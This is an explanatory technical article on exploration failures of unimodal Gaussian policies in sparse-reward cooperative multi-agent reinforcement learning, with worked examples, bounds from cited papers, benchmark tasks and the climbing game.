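# Why unimodal policies fail to explore in sparse-reward cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what multimodal policies change

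## Learning as a team from a shared and rare reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, from its environment. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at the same time and all receive the same reward. Typical applications include robot swarms, autonomous cars and traffic signals. Exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences the agents do not yet know, is a long-standing difficulty. It is hardest when the reward is sparse, meaning zero until the team has completed a whole task or a large part of one.

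Some researchers attribute part of this difficulty to the shape of the probability distribution from which each agent draws its actions. In most algorithms for continuous actions, such as applying torque to a joint, that distribution has a single peak.

*CPIG* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a task named Reacher4, in which two agents share one robot arm and each turns one joint. In the sparse version, the team earns its reward only after the tip of the arm has touched all four targets around it. (The paper also describes the goal as bringing the tip close to one of the four, but its rule for the sparse reward requires all of them.) The position of the tip depends on both joints, so neither agent can steer it alone, and touching only three targets earns nothing. If, for illustration, random motion touched each target in one episode out of ten, independently of the others, the team would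 earn the reward in about one episode in 10,000.

### The game and the policy

The simplest formal model is the cooperative Markov game. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a single reward function r(s, a), where s is the current state and a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action, one action from each agent. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less. At every step, all agents act at once, the state changes, and every agent receives the same reward.

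In a Markov game, each agent sees the full state. Agents in real teams rarely do, and the partially observed version is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It adds a set of observations for each agent and the probability of each observation. In Reacher4, an agent observes local information such as angular velocity. If the current observation doesn't show which targets the tip has already touched, the agent needs memory. For this reason, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines policies over the whole history of an agent's observations and actions.

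The number of possible policies grows quickly because each agent acts on its history of observations. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and the task lasts four steps. By Amato's counting formula, each agent has 15 possible observation histories and therefore 2¹⁵ deterministic policies, so the pair has 2³⁰, or just over a billion. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. Theorists therefore often work with Markov games instead. Zhong and colleagues, for example, assume full observability in their proofs but let agents act on partial observations in their experiments.

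A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to a probability distribution over its actions. The joint policy is the distribution over the actions of all agents taken together. In nearly all the work discussed here it is factorised:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s)

Each agent draws its action independently after receiving its observation. The agents controlling the arm's two joints can learn compatible policies, but when they act, neither can use its own random draw to predict the other's.

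### Learning from returns

The team tries to increase its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 200 steps from now adds only about 0.13 to the current return.

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly. In the plainest of them, REINFORCE, the change after an action is proportional to

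G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the return that followed and the gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable. Good returns thus make the actions before them more likely. The same formula shows what a sparse reward does. If every episode so far has ended with G = 0, every update is zero too, and the algorithm has no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless flail.

Raw returns are noisy, so most modern methods also train a critic to estimate future reward. The most useful critics estimate the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after joint action a in state s. The policy is called the actor, and training the two together is called actor-critic learning. The critic learns from rewards, and the actor shifts towards actions with high estimated values.

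When the shoulder and elbow are separate agents, the value of a shoulder swing depends on what the elbow does at the same time. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) handles this by averaging the critic's value of one agent's action over what the other agents currently do. If the elbow almost always moves the wrong way, the correct shoulder swing has a low average value, however good it would be if the elbow moved correctly.

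The critic usually gets its information through centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the full state, the other agents' policies and a joint value estimate. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes the main policy-gradient form of CTDE as one centralised critic that updates a separate actor for each agent. For the arm, the critic may see both joints and all four targets, while each actor reads only its own sensors.

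### The Gaussian policy

For continuous actions, the default actor samples from a Gaussian, or bell curve. A neural network takes the observation and outputs a mean μ, and either the network or a separate parameter supplies a spread σ. The agent's action is μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. When an action has several components, each usually gets its own mean and spread.

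There are good reasons for this default. Sampling costs one pass through the network and one random draw. The density has a short formula, which matters because many algorithms need it: the PPO family, for instance, compares how probable an action is under the new policy and under the old one. The gradients are simple as well. For the mean,

∂ log π / ∂μ = (a − μ) / σ²,

so an action that turned out better than expected pulls the mean towards itself. Even the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, has a closed form, ½ log(2πeσ²) per component. More flexible policies can lose some of these conveniences. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing to Coordinate*, name the lack of a computable density as a main obstacle to using diffusion models, which turn noise into an action through several learned steps.

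A Gaussian policy has only one mode, or peak in its probability distribution. Here, a mode is a cluster of actions that the policy tries often. Suppose a torque of −0.5 swings the arm towards one target and +0.5 towards another, while a torque near zero leaves the tip between them. A Gaussian centred at zero most often tries torques that reach neither target. One centred at +0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 produces a torque of −0.5 or lower about once in 3.5 million draws. A wide Gaussian reaches both targets but wastes many actions. A multimodal policy, whose distribution can have several separate peaks in the same situation, could put half its probability near each torque and little between them.

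### Getting stuck, and paying for randomness

A local optimum is a behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would do better. The matching idea for teams is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can raise the return by changing only its own policy. In a cooperative game, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but many mediocre joint policies are too.

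*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a small game in which two agents each choose A, B or C once. The pairs (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) are all equilibria and give rewards of 5, 10 and 20. Both agents start with probability 0.6 on A and 0.2 on each of the others, to imitate a team that early learning has biased towards an acceptable choice. MAPPO, a standard algorithm, then converges quickly to (A, A), the worst of the three equilibria. Liu and colleagues blame the objective, which penalises one agent for leaving A while its partner stays. The failure can't be due to a restricted policy shape, such as a Gaussian, because these agents can assign any probabilities to the three actions.

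Their remedy is maximum-entropy learning, which pays the agents for staying random. The objective becomes the expected sum of

reward + α × (entropy of agent 1's policy + … + entropy of agent n's policy),

where the temperature α sets the price of randomness; α = 0 gives back the ordinary objective. At the corresponding equilibrium, each agent plays every action with a probability that grows exponentially with its averaged value, so no action disappears altogether. In the three-action game this was enough to reach (C, C).

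A policy can have high entropy without having several modes, because one broad peak can have more entropy than two narrow ones. A maximum-entropy algorithm with Gaussian actors can therefore keep the arm moving very randomly without concentrating its attempts on two separate swings.

### Test suites and baselines

Most experiments in this literature use three families of simulated tasks. The multi-agent particle environments (MPE) are flat worlds with simple physics, where particles move, communicate and interact with landmarks. Multi-agent MuJoCo takes simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine and divides each robot's joints among several agents; "2x3" after a robot's name means two agents with three joints each. SMAX is a fast reimplementation of small StarCraft battles, written in the JAX programming framework, that models units as discs on a plane.

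The cooperative MPE tasks and the MuJoCo robot tasks have dense rewards by default. At every step, particles get a reward based on their distance from the landmarks, and walking robots get one based on their speed. Fu and colleagues make the rewards sparse by giving them only for reaching a goal.

| Task | Team | When the sparse reward arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, also known as Spread (MPE) | several particles, as many landmarks | when particles cover all landmarks at the same time |
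| Reference (MPE) | two particles, each told only the other's landmark | when both stand at their own landmarks at the same time |
| Reacher4 (MuJoCo) | two agents, one joint each | after the tip has touched all four targets |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | two agents with three joints each, or six with one | after the robot has advanced a set distance |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | three agents, one joint each | after the robot has advanced a set distance |

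Even these tasks are not entirely sparse. Navigation keeps its penalty for collisions, and every method that Fu and colleagues test scores below zero on the sparse Hopper, so that task must also keep some penalty. Other papers leave the rewards dense. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use the MuJoCo suite as a standard benchmark, and their scores of around 6,000 on its four-legged Ant robot are in line with the ordinary dense reward. Evidence from truly rare rewards is therefore scarcer than one would expect from the number of papers on exploration.

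SMAX's reward is only partly sparse. According to *JaxMARL* (2023), which introduced SMAX, half of the total return comes from depleting the enemies' health and half from winning, so a losing team still gets some guidance. *JaxMARL* and *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) both describe a discrete action space with four movement directions, stop, and an attack for each enemy. Zhang and colleagues, however, count two SMAX battles among their continuous-action tasks, so they must be running a modified version, and their scores there are not directly comparable with those from the discrete game.

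The recurring baselines are MAPPO, HATD3 and HASAC. MAPPO is the multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. It uses Gaussian actors for continuous actions and needs fresh experience for every round of updates. HATD3, from Zhong and colleagues, trains deterministic actors, reuses old experience, and updates the agents one after another so that each can adapt to the changes before it. It explores by adding random noise to the actors' outputs, so its action distribution also has a single peak. HASAC, from Liu and colleagues, is the maximum-entropy method. Its theory calls for policies of arbitrary shape, but in continuous tasks it approximates them with Gaussians. The theory behind HATD3 guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, and HASAC's to the entropy-adjusted counterpart, but neither determines which equilibrium the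 team reaches.

### The claim under study

Fu and colleagues argue that existing methods are prone to local optima because they rely on unimodal policies. Zhang and colleagues argue that the limited expressiveness of Gaussian policies severely hinders exploration, and that the problem worsens as the number of agents grows.

This claim is about the search, and only indirectly about the behaviour the search should find. Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so an optimal policy need not have several peaks. Fu and colleagues accept this and expect flexible policies to shrink back towards one mode as they near the optimum. Extra peaks would help earlier, before the arm has touched all four targets, when the team has no reward to show which swing is worth repeating. If the claim is right, replacing the Gaussian with a multimodal policy, without changing anything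 else in the algorithm, should let a team find rewards it would otherwise miss.

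## How a unimodal policy stops exploring

The problem arises even with a single agent, where it is easier to follow. In each round of learning, the critic assigns a value to every action, and these values define an ideal distribution that may have several peaks. The algorithm then replaces this distribution with the nearest Gaussian, which has only one peak.

### Soft Q-learning

The idea of keeping several promising actions in play is older than the multi-agent work. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, introduced soft Q-learning, a single-agent method for the maximum-entropy objective. With temperature α, the best policy for this objective is

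π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α),

where Q counts future entropy as well as future reward, and V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a Boltzmann distribution. An action whose value is higher by α is about 2.7 times as likely, and two equally good actions are equally likely however far apart they lie. If the critic has several high peaks, so does the policy.

Drawing samples from such a distribution is hard when actions are continuous. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a network that turns random noise into actions. Each update moves the sampled actions towards higher values and away from one another. Without the repulsion between samples, they would collapse onto one action, and the method would closely resemble DDPG, a standard algorithm that explores by adding noise to the output of a deterministic actor.

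Experiments compared soft Q-learning with DDPG as the baseline. In one test, a simulated snake earned reward for swimming fast in either direction, with a larger reward past a finish line on the forward side. The snake ended up swimming forward in every soft Q-learning run, but settled on swimming backward in 20% of the DDPG runs. In another test, a four-legged robot had to choose between two passages that looked identical at first, one of which led to a barrier. The robot found the open passage in all the soft Q-learning runs, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs.

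These results are consistent with the idea, but they don't isolate the effect of the extra peaks, because DDPG also lacks the entropy bonus and the experiments did not include a Gaussian policy with the same bonus. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the popular successor to soft Q-learning and the single-agent algorithm on which HASAC is modeled, kept the entropy bonus. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (He, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAC's first version used mixtures of Gaussians and later versions used a single Gaussian, possibly because there was no good gradient estimator for mixtures.

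### Projecting the target onto a Gaussian

In an algorithm of the SAC type, the update for one agent runs as follows:

1. The critic estimates the value of each action. In a team, this is the averaged action value, written Q̄.
2. These values define the Boltzmann target, which is proportional to exp(Q̄(s, a)/α).
3. The algorithm adjusts the mean and spread of the Gaussian π to make KL(π || target) as small as possible.

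KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(π || target) is the average of log π(a) − log target(a) over actions a drawn from π. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *HA-DiPO*, derive this step for one agent in a team whose teammates' policies stay fixed. For any policy of that agent,

expected value + α × entropy = α log Z − α × KL(π || target),

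where Z is the constant that normalises the target. Since Z does not depend on the policy, maximising value plus entropy is the same as minimising the KL.

*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAC and many other actor-critic algorithms as versions of this update. As α approaches zero, the update's gradient approaches that of plain actor-critic learning, up to a scale factor. The description fits MAPPO only loosely because PPO does not learn action values.

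Because the average runs over the policy's own actions, the KL is large when the policy takes actions that are very unlikely under the target, but barely changes when the policy leaves out likely ones. Suppose the target has two equal Gaussian peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian policy that matches the right-hand peak has twice the target's density there, because the target puts only half its probability on that side. The log ratio is therefore ln 2 for nearly every action the policy takes, and the KL is about 0.69. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 covers both peaks, but most of its actions fall where the target has almost no probability, so its KL is about 18. Even the best Gaussian centred at zero has a KL of about 16, so the projection drops one of the peaks.

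| Gaussian policy | KL(policy \|\| target) | KL(target \|\| policy) |
|---|---|---|
| copies one peak | 0.69 | 99 |
| covers both peaks | 18 | 1.6 |

The last column shows the result of swapping the two distributions. This version, called mass-covering, averages over the target's actions, so it heavily penalizes missing a peak and favors the broad Gaussian. A few algorithms use it, but it doesn't solve the Gaussian's problem, because only about a fifth of the broad policy's actions land within 0.2 of either peak. Shah and colleagues warn that mass-covering updates can perform poorly for this reason.

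When the peaks are unequal, a Gaussian on the heaviest one has the lowest KL. Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025) therefore expect the projection to push a Gaussian towards the region of highest value, in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*. But gradient descent may never get it there, because it moves the Gaussian in small steps. In the example above, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 has to pass through zero to get from −1 to 1, and its KL there exceeds 40. So a policy that starts near the poorer peak will usually stay there.

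Once the policy has dropped a peak, the agent stops trying the actions under it, so the critic gets no new data on them. If one of those actions would have led to a large reward later, the agent is unlikely to discover it. Some algorithms also multiply the Boltzmann target by the old policy to make each update gradual, which makes a lost peak harder to recover. For example, a Gaussian that has settled on 1 with standard deviation 0.1 has a density at −1 that is e²⁰⁰ times smaller than at its centre. The critic's values would have to outweigh that factor for the second peak to return to the target.

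A Gaussian policy can have two peaks in one technical case. Many implementations use tanh to squash the Gaussian's output into a bounded range, and if the Gaussian is wide enough, this creates a peak on both sides of the range. For this reason, Li, Xiao and colleagues call the Gaussian unimodal only before squashing. But for a Gaussian centred at zero, the probability density between the peaks is much lower than at the peaks only when they are close to the limits, so squashing rarely helps when the good actions lie elsewhere.

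### A goal that the Gaussian misses

Zhang and colleagues constructed a small problem in which a Gaussian policy misses almost all of the available reward. The agent starts in state s₀ and chooses one real number a. It immediately receives

r(a) = −10a² + 2.7 exp(−250(a + 0.5)²) + 2.7 exp(−250(a − 0.5)²).

The first term penalises large actions, and the other two add narrow bumps at −0.5 and 0.5. The reward is 0 at an action of 0 and 0.2 at −0.5 and 0.5. Between 0 and each bump, it drops to about −1.4, and beyond the bumps it falls without limit. The reward is higher than at 0 only in two intervals, each about 0.04 wide.

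The action −0.5 can also take the agent to a goal state s₁, which gives a reward of 20,000. This happens with probability 0.005, and the probability falls quickly for neighbouring actions. Otherwise, the agent lands in a final state with no reward. Even with a discount factor of 0.1, the goal adds 0.1 × 0.005 × 20,000 = 10 to the value of −0.5, bringing it to about 10.2, compared with 0 for the centre.

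The algorithm is a gradual one whose target is the old policy multiplied by exp(0.01 × Q). Zhang and colleagues ran it once with Gaussian policies and once with no restriction on the policy's shape, taking 200 actions per epoch, or round of updates. At epoch 20 both policies were bell curves around zero. Neither had tried enough actions near ±0.5 for the bumps to appear in the critic, which was roughly −10a². By epoch 100 the bumps had appeared in the critic, and the unrestricted policy was gaining probability at both, while the Gaussian stayed at zero and kept narrowing. By epoch 150 the unrestricted policy had reached the goal and converged on −0.5.

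Their Theorem 3.1 makes the failure precise for a version with 32 actions per epoch. It assumes that the critic is exactly right about r(a), including both bumps, and lacks only the goal, which the agent hasn't reached yet. If the current policy is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², the theorem states that after the update

- the mean is still 0, and
- the precision, 1/σ², has grown by at least 0.128.

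If the variance starts at 0.1, the probability of ever reaching the goal is at most 0.45.

The mean stays at zero because the two bumps push it equally in opposite directions. The precision grows because a wider Gaussian loses more from the penalty than it gains from the bumps. The penalty alone would raise the precision by 0.2 per epoch. The bumps reduce this increase by at most 0.072 for any σ, so the precision grows by at least 0.128 per epoch. At the starting variance, the policy's average reward in s₀ is about −0.78 per action. This average rises towards 0 as the policy narrows, so the policy does improve on the rewards it has sampled so far. Perfect symmetry isn't required, since the same inequality implies that a mean slightly off zero drifts back.

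Under the same assumptions, an unrestricted policy becomes more likely to choose actions close to 0.5 relative to actions close to 0. The ratio of the two probabilities rises by 0.2% per epoch, because r(0.5) is 0.2 higher than r(0) and the update multiplies that difference by 0.01. For the Gaussian, the ratio falls by at least 1.6% per epoch. The same holds at −0.5. Given enough epochs, the unrestricted policy would therefore reach the goal, although the theorem covers only the Gaussian.

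### Where the 0.45 comes from

Write L for the precision. One action drawn from the Gaussian reaches the goal with a probability of at most

0.005 × √(L / (L + 500)) × exp(−62.5 L / (L + 500)).

This is the goal's success probability averaged over the Gaussian. It is about 1 in 4,900 at the start (L = 10), 1 in 11,300 at L = 20, and 1 in 195,000 at L = 50, which the policy reaches by epoch 313 at the latest. Nearly all of the agent's chances therefore come in the first few hundred epochs.

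To bound the total, we can assume that L grows as slowly as the theorem allows, so that L = 10 + 0.128k in epoch k. Adding up the probabilities for 32 actions per epoch then gives about 0.59. (For very large L the formula levels off at a tiny constant, so after 150,000 epochs the proof uses a sharper bound, which makes the remainder negligible.) When many independent attempts each have a small chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 1 − exp(−sum), here 1 − exp(−0.59) ≈ 0.45.

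The result depends heavily on the number of actions per epoch. With the plotted run's 200 actions instead of 32, the sum is about 3.7 and the bound rises above 0.97, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem therefore can't explain why the plotted Gaussian failed. It also concerns only whether the agent reaches the goal once, and a single visit may not be enough to learn from. The theorem does show that the policy stops exploring even when the critic estimates the immediate rewards perfectly. Zhang and colleagues extend the example to teams, where the bound shrinks with every added agent.

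### Why a larger entropy bonus is no cure

The algorithm in this example does not reward randomness. An entropy bonus would, but it can only make a Gaussian policy wider. The bonus was enough in the three-action game of Liu and colleagues, where the agents could give each action any probability.

Some widening would help in the example. The best Gaussian centred at zero has a standard deviation of about 0.5 and reaches the goal about once in 3,700 actions, so the agent would eventually reach it if the bonus held the policy at that width. A policy with half its probability concentrated tightly at −0.5 would succeed about once in 400 actions. The wide Gaussian also performs poorly in s₀, earning about −2.2 per action, and it would have to narrow again to benefit from the goal.

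He and colleagues studied the effect of the bonus more systematically in a bandit, a problem with a single decision and no later states. The reward has two equal peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. For each of 15 values of the temperature α, they ran a standard optimiser from 100 random starting points to find stationary points, which are policies that no small adjustment improves or worsens to first order. They did this for a Gaussian policy and for a mixture of two Gaussians.

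With a small α, the best Gaussian sits on one peak and ignores the other. At α = 0.26 and 0.3, it sits between the peaks, where it has much more entropy but collects less reward. The Gaussian does not concentrate its samples on both peaks at any setting. From about 0.22 to 0.3, both kinds of policy have stationary points, but the mixture earns more reward because it keeps one component on each peak. From 0.325 upwards, the optimiser found no stationary point for the Gaussian. The mixture still had one at 0.45, and an appendix puts its limit slightly higher, at 0.5.

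The stationary points are missing because a Gaussian's entropy grows with the logarithm of its spread, without limit, while the reward it can lose by spreading out is bounded. He and colleagues prove that no stationary point exists once α exceeds twice the largest possible size of the reward. Above that threshold, widening the Gaussian always improves the algorithm's objective. A mixture has the same problem when α is large enough, but its threshold is never lower, because a mixture can always represent a single Gaussian.

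Part of this failure comes from the Gaussian's unlimited range rather than its single peak. Real controllers have a finite range of actions, so the policy would end up almost uniformly random instead of spreading forever. Shah and colleagues ran more than 33,000 experiments on a control task from a water treatment plant. Gaussian policies with a common gradient estimator were among the least reliable configurations, while bounded distributions combined with adaptive update schedules were robust. Replacing a Gaussian can therefore help even if the replacement also has only one peak.

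A large bonus also causes problems in tasks that require precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) reports control problems in which maximum-entropy algorithms failed and algorithms without the bonus succeeded, because the bonus steered learning away from the precise, low-entropy behaviour that the tasks needed. Reacher4 may be such a task, since random joint movements help the agents find a target but make it harder to bring the tip of the arm to all four.

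### When the critic is flat

The argument so far holds only if the critic already has peaks. If Q is the same for every action, so is exp(Q/α), and the Boltzmann target is uniform. If the algorithm also multiplies exp(Q/α) by the old policy, the target is just the old policy, and the update changes nothing. Even a multimodal policy then has no peaks in the critic to represent. In a task with a truly sparse reward, this is the case until the first success.

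In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) calculated how slowly a Gaussian policy learns when its target is small and far away. Their agent chooses a sequence of velocities, and nearly all of its reward depends on whether it ends close to a target point. It learns with REINFORCE and a fixed amount of exploration noise. Let d be the distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, in units that combine the size of the target with the spread of the noise. When d is large, the learning signal shrinks roughly as exp(−d²/2), and the learning time grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d². Increasing d from 3 to 5 multiplies the learning time by about a thousand. Learning also slows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps per episode.

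This slowness does not come from a missing peak, because there is only one target and a Gaussian could represent the best policy. More exploration noise makes the target effectively larger, so one broad peak is a sensible way to search in this setting. Vastola and Rajan also found that learning time grows only polynomially when the situation varies a lot from episode to episode, again with an ordinary Gaussian. When rewards are rare, a unimodal policy can therefore fail for reasons that extra peaks do not address.

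The example from Zhang and colleagues avoids the flat case by design. Its large reward is rare, but the small reward at −0.5 marks the action that leads to it. If the way to the goal were at 0.25 instead, where the immediate reward is about −0.6, the unrestricted policy would reduce the probability of that action, relative to the centre, at least as fast as the Gaussian does. It succeeds in the original problem because it follows small rewards that happen to lead to the large one. At epoch 20, before the critic had learned those small rewards, the two policies were the same.

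However, learned critics are rarely perfectly flat. He and colleagues trained a mixture policy on two versions of MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb a hill. One version rewards progress up the hill, and the other does not. In a sample run with the progress reward, the critic was smooth and the policy soon had a single peak. Without that reward, the critic was rougher and often had several peaks, and the policy kept trying both directions for longer. Mixtures also had a larger advantage over single Gaussians in the version without the progress reward. The usual version of MountainCar without this reward subtracts one point for every step until the car arrives, so the critic may rate untried actions above tried ones, which would explain some of the peaks.

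The critic learns even less when the reward stays at exactly zero. In the sparse version of Reacher4, until the team has touched all four targets in one episode, any peaks in its critic must come from approximation error or from some other term in the reward, and they need not be near a useful swing. By the Boltzmann argument, multimodal policies should therefore have an advantage once the critic has some information about where the reward is, but the argument gives no reason to expect them to find the first reward sooner.

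## Why more agents deepen the trap

Adding agents makes exploration harder in three ways that papers often treat as one. Each added agent can itself get stuck. Some rewards arrive only when every agent succeeds at the same time. And an agent can mistake a good action for a bad one because its partners are still acting at random. Fu and colleagues, for example, blame unimodal policies both for lacking expressiveness and for overfitting to the other agents' behaviour, but a multimodal policy might fix only one of these separate faults.

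### Agents that get stuck separately

Zhang and colleagues extend their one-agent example to a team of n. In the start state, each agent i picks a real number aᵢ, and the team receives r(a₁) + … + r(aₙ), where r is the same function as before. Each agent then succeeds or fails independently, with the same chance as in the one-agent example (0.005 at −0.5). The next reward depends on the number of successes:

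- If k agents succeed and at least one fails, the team receives 20,000 × k.
- If all n succeed, the team receives between 30,000 and 40,000, depending on how close the agents' next actions are to zero.

After that, the rewards stop.

Proposition 3.2 bounds the probability that a team of n agents with Gaussian policies ever reaches the state in which all of them have succeeded. Under the same assumptions as Theorem 3.1, the one-agent result, the bound is 0.45ⁿ, or about 0.20 for two agents, 0.018 for five and 0.0003 for ten.

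The proof has two steps:

1. The averaged action value for agent i is r(aᵢ) plus a term that depends only on the other agents. This term is the same for all of agent i's actions, so it cancels when the algorithm normalises the target. Until its first success, each agent therefore learns as if it were alone, and its chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.45.
2. The team cannot reach the all-success state unless every agent succeeds at some point in training. These n events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

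As in the one-agent theorem, the bound is sensitive to the amount of data. With 200 actions per epoch instead of 32, the bound for five agents rises from 0.018 to about 0.88.

The multiplication is correct, but the game is a poor model of coordination. With two agents, the rewards are almost exactly additive: one success yields 20,000 and two yield up to 40,000. Neither agent's best first action depends on what the other does, so the agents cannot miscoordinate. Adding agents also doesn't have to increase the share of the reward that the team misses. If each agent had exactly a 0.45 chance of finding its reward, on average 45% of the agents would find it in a team of any size, although the chance that all of them find it would shrink as the team grew.

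In larger teams, the all-success state does not give the highest reward. With five agents, four successes give a reward of 80,000, at least twice the reward for five. The all-success state is also nearly unreachable for any policy, because all n agents must succeed in the same step. A team that always played −0.5 would reach it once in 40,000 attempts with two agents and once in 320 billion with five.

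Showing that extra peaks help more in larger teams would also require a success rate for multimodal policies, which Zhang and colleagues do not prove. They plot a two-agent run in which the Gaussian team stays near zero return while the unrestricted team comes close to the best possible return. For unrestricted policies with finite sets of states and actions, their appendix bounds the Nash gap, which is the most that any single agent could gain by changing its policy alone. With exact updates, the bound on the average squared gap is proportional to n/K after K epochs. If each update misses its target slightly, the bound gains a term proportional to n² times the error.

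These guarantees allow for slower learning and more harmful errors in larger teams, whatever the shape of the policies. However, they assume that the critic's value estimates are already correct for every action, including untried ones, so they cannot show that a multimodal team would find the hidden reward.

### Rewards that need everyone at once

In the sparse version of Navigation, the agents receive a reward only when they cover all landmarks at the same time. Suppose each of n agents does its part with probability p in a given episode, independently of the others. The team then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.1, two agents succeed on average once in 100 episodes, and five agents once in 100,000.

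This is a different problem from the one behind the 0.45ⁿ bound. In the game of Zhang and colleagues, agents can succeed at different times, and each success pays on its own. In Navigation, an agent that does its part while a teammate fails gets no reward to learn from. The difference in average waiting time is large, even with the same p = 0.1:

| Team | Until every agent has succeeded at least once | Until all agents succeed in the same episode |
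|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 15 episodes | 100 episodes |
| 5 agents | 22 episodes | 100,000 episodes |

The exponent magnifies improvements too. If a better policy doubled p from 0.1 to 0.2, five agents would succeed 32 times as often. But while the critic is still flat, a multimodal policy has no such advantage and could just as well lower p by spreading probability over several useless peaks.

Agents can also search together instead of independently. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task called Push-Box, in which two agents must push a heavy box to a particular place before they receive any reward. The paper also calculates how much coordination reduces the number of steps needed to explore a simple game with m joint actions. Agents that choose at random need about m ln m steps on average to try every joint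 action, while agents that always agree on the least-tried one need only m.

Agreeing on what to try next speeds up the search by a factor that is small compared with m, the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. By the same formula, random search takes about 1.2 million steps to try them all. Coordinated search is about 12 times faster but still takes 100,000 steps. *MESA* (2024) likewise proves, for a two-agent game, that uniform exploration needs a number of steps at least proportional to the number of joint actions before the critic identifies the best one.

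Liu, Jain and colleagues avoid this growth by searching small parts of the state first. On a 10 × 10 grid, two agents and a box have a million possible arrangements, and five agents and a box have a trillion. The box has only 100 possible locations, however many agents there are, and the reward depends only on where the box is. This method relies on the structure of the task and works with both unimodal and multimodal policies.

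### Relative overgeneralisation

Agents may learn to avoid the actions that produce the best reward, even after they have seen that reward. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem, known as relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer a worse Nash equilibrium to a better one because their actions in the worse one earn more reward when their partners act arbitrarily.

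The standard example is the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Agents A and B each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. The averages below are each action's payoff when the partner chooses uniformly at random.

| | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
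| B plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| B plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| A's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best joint action is (1, 1), but action 1 yields −30 if the partner plays 2. If B chooses uniformly, A averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3 with action 1 and (0 + 6 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.7 with action 3. B also does best on average with action 3. If B split its remaining plays evenly between actions 2 and 3, action 1 would be A's best choice only when B played it more than about 65% of the time. The corresponding threshold for B is about 61%, so neither agent has a reason to switch to action 1 before the other does.

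Claus and Boutilier tracked two Q-learning agents in this game. The agents first settled on (3, 3), with a payoff of 5. B then switched to action 2, which did better against A's action 3, and A eventually switched to action 2 as well. They stayed at (2, 2), with a payoff of 7. If only one agent then switches to action 1, the payoff drops from 7 to −30. If each agent still tried action 1 in 5% of rounds, they would try it together only once in 400 rounds, and the action's average payoff would be about −28.

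In a second game from Claus and Boutilier, two joint actions earn a reward of 10 and a safe one earns 2. If each agent aims for a different one of the two good joint actions, the reward is k, which is zero or negative. Against a uniformly random partner, each good action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the good actions look worse than the safe one whenever k is below −8. In their experiments, the agents reached one of the good joint actions less often as the penalty grew.

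Relative overgeneralisation requires either a safe action that gives some reward or a penalty for failed attempts. Navigation's collision penalty could have this effect, for example. The problem does not arise in a perfectly sparse task, where success gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives exactly 0, because an action that sometimes leads to success has a higher average reward than one that never does.

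When the trap exists, more agents make it harder to leave. Suppose a risky action pays 11 if everyone takes it and −30 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 5. The risky action is worth taking only if the probability that all the partners take it is above 85%. A single partner must therefore take it more than 85% of the time, but four partners acting independently must each take it more than 96% of the time.

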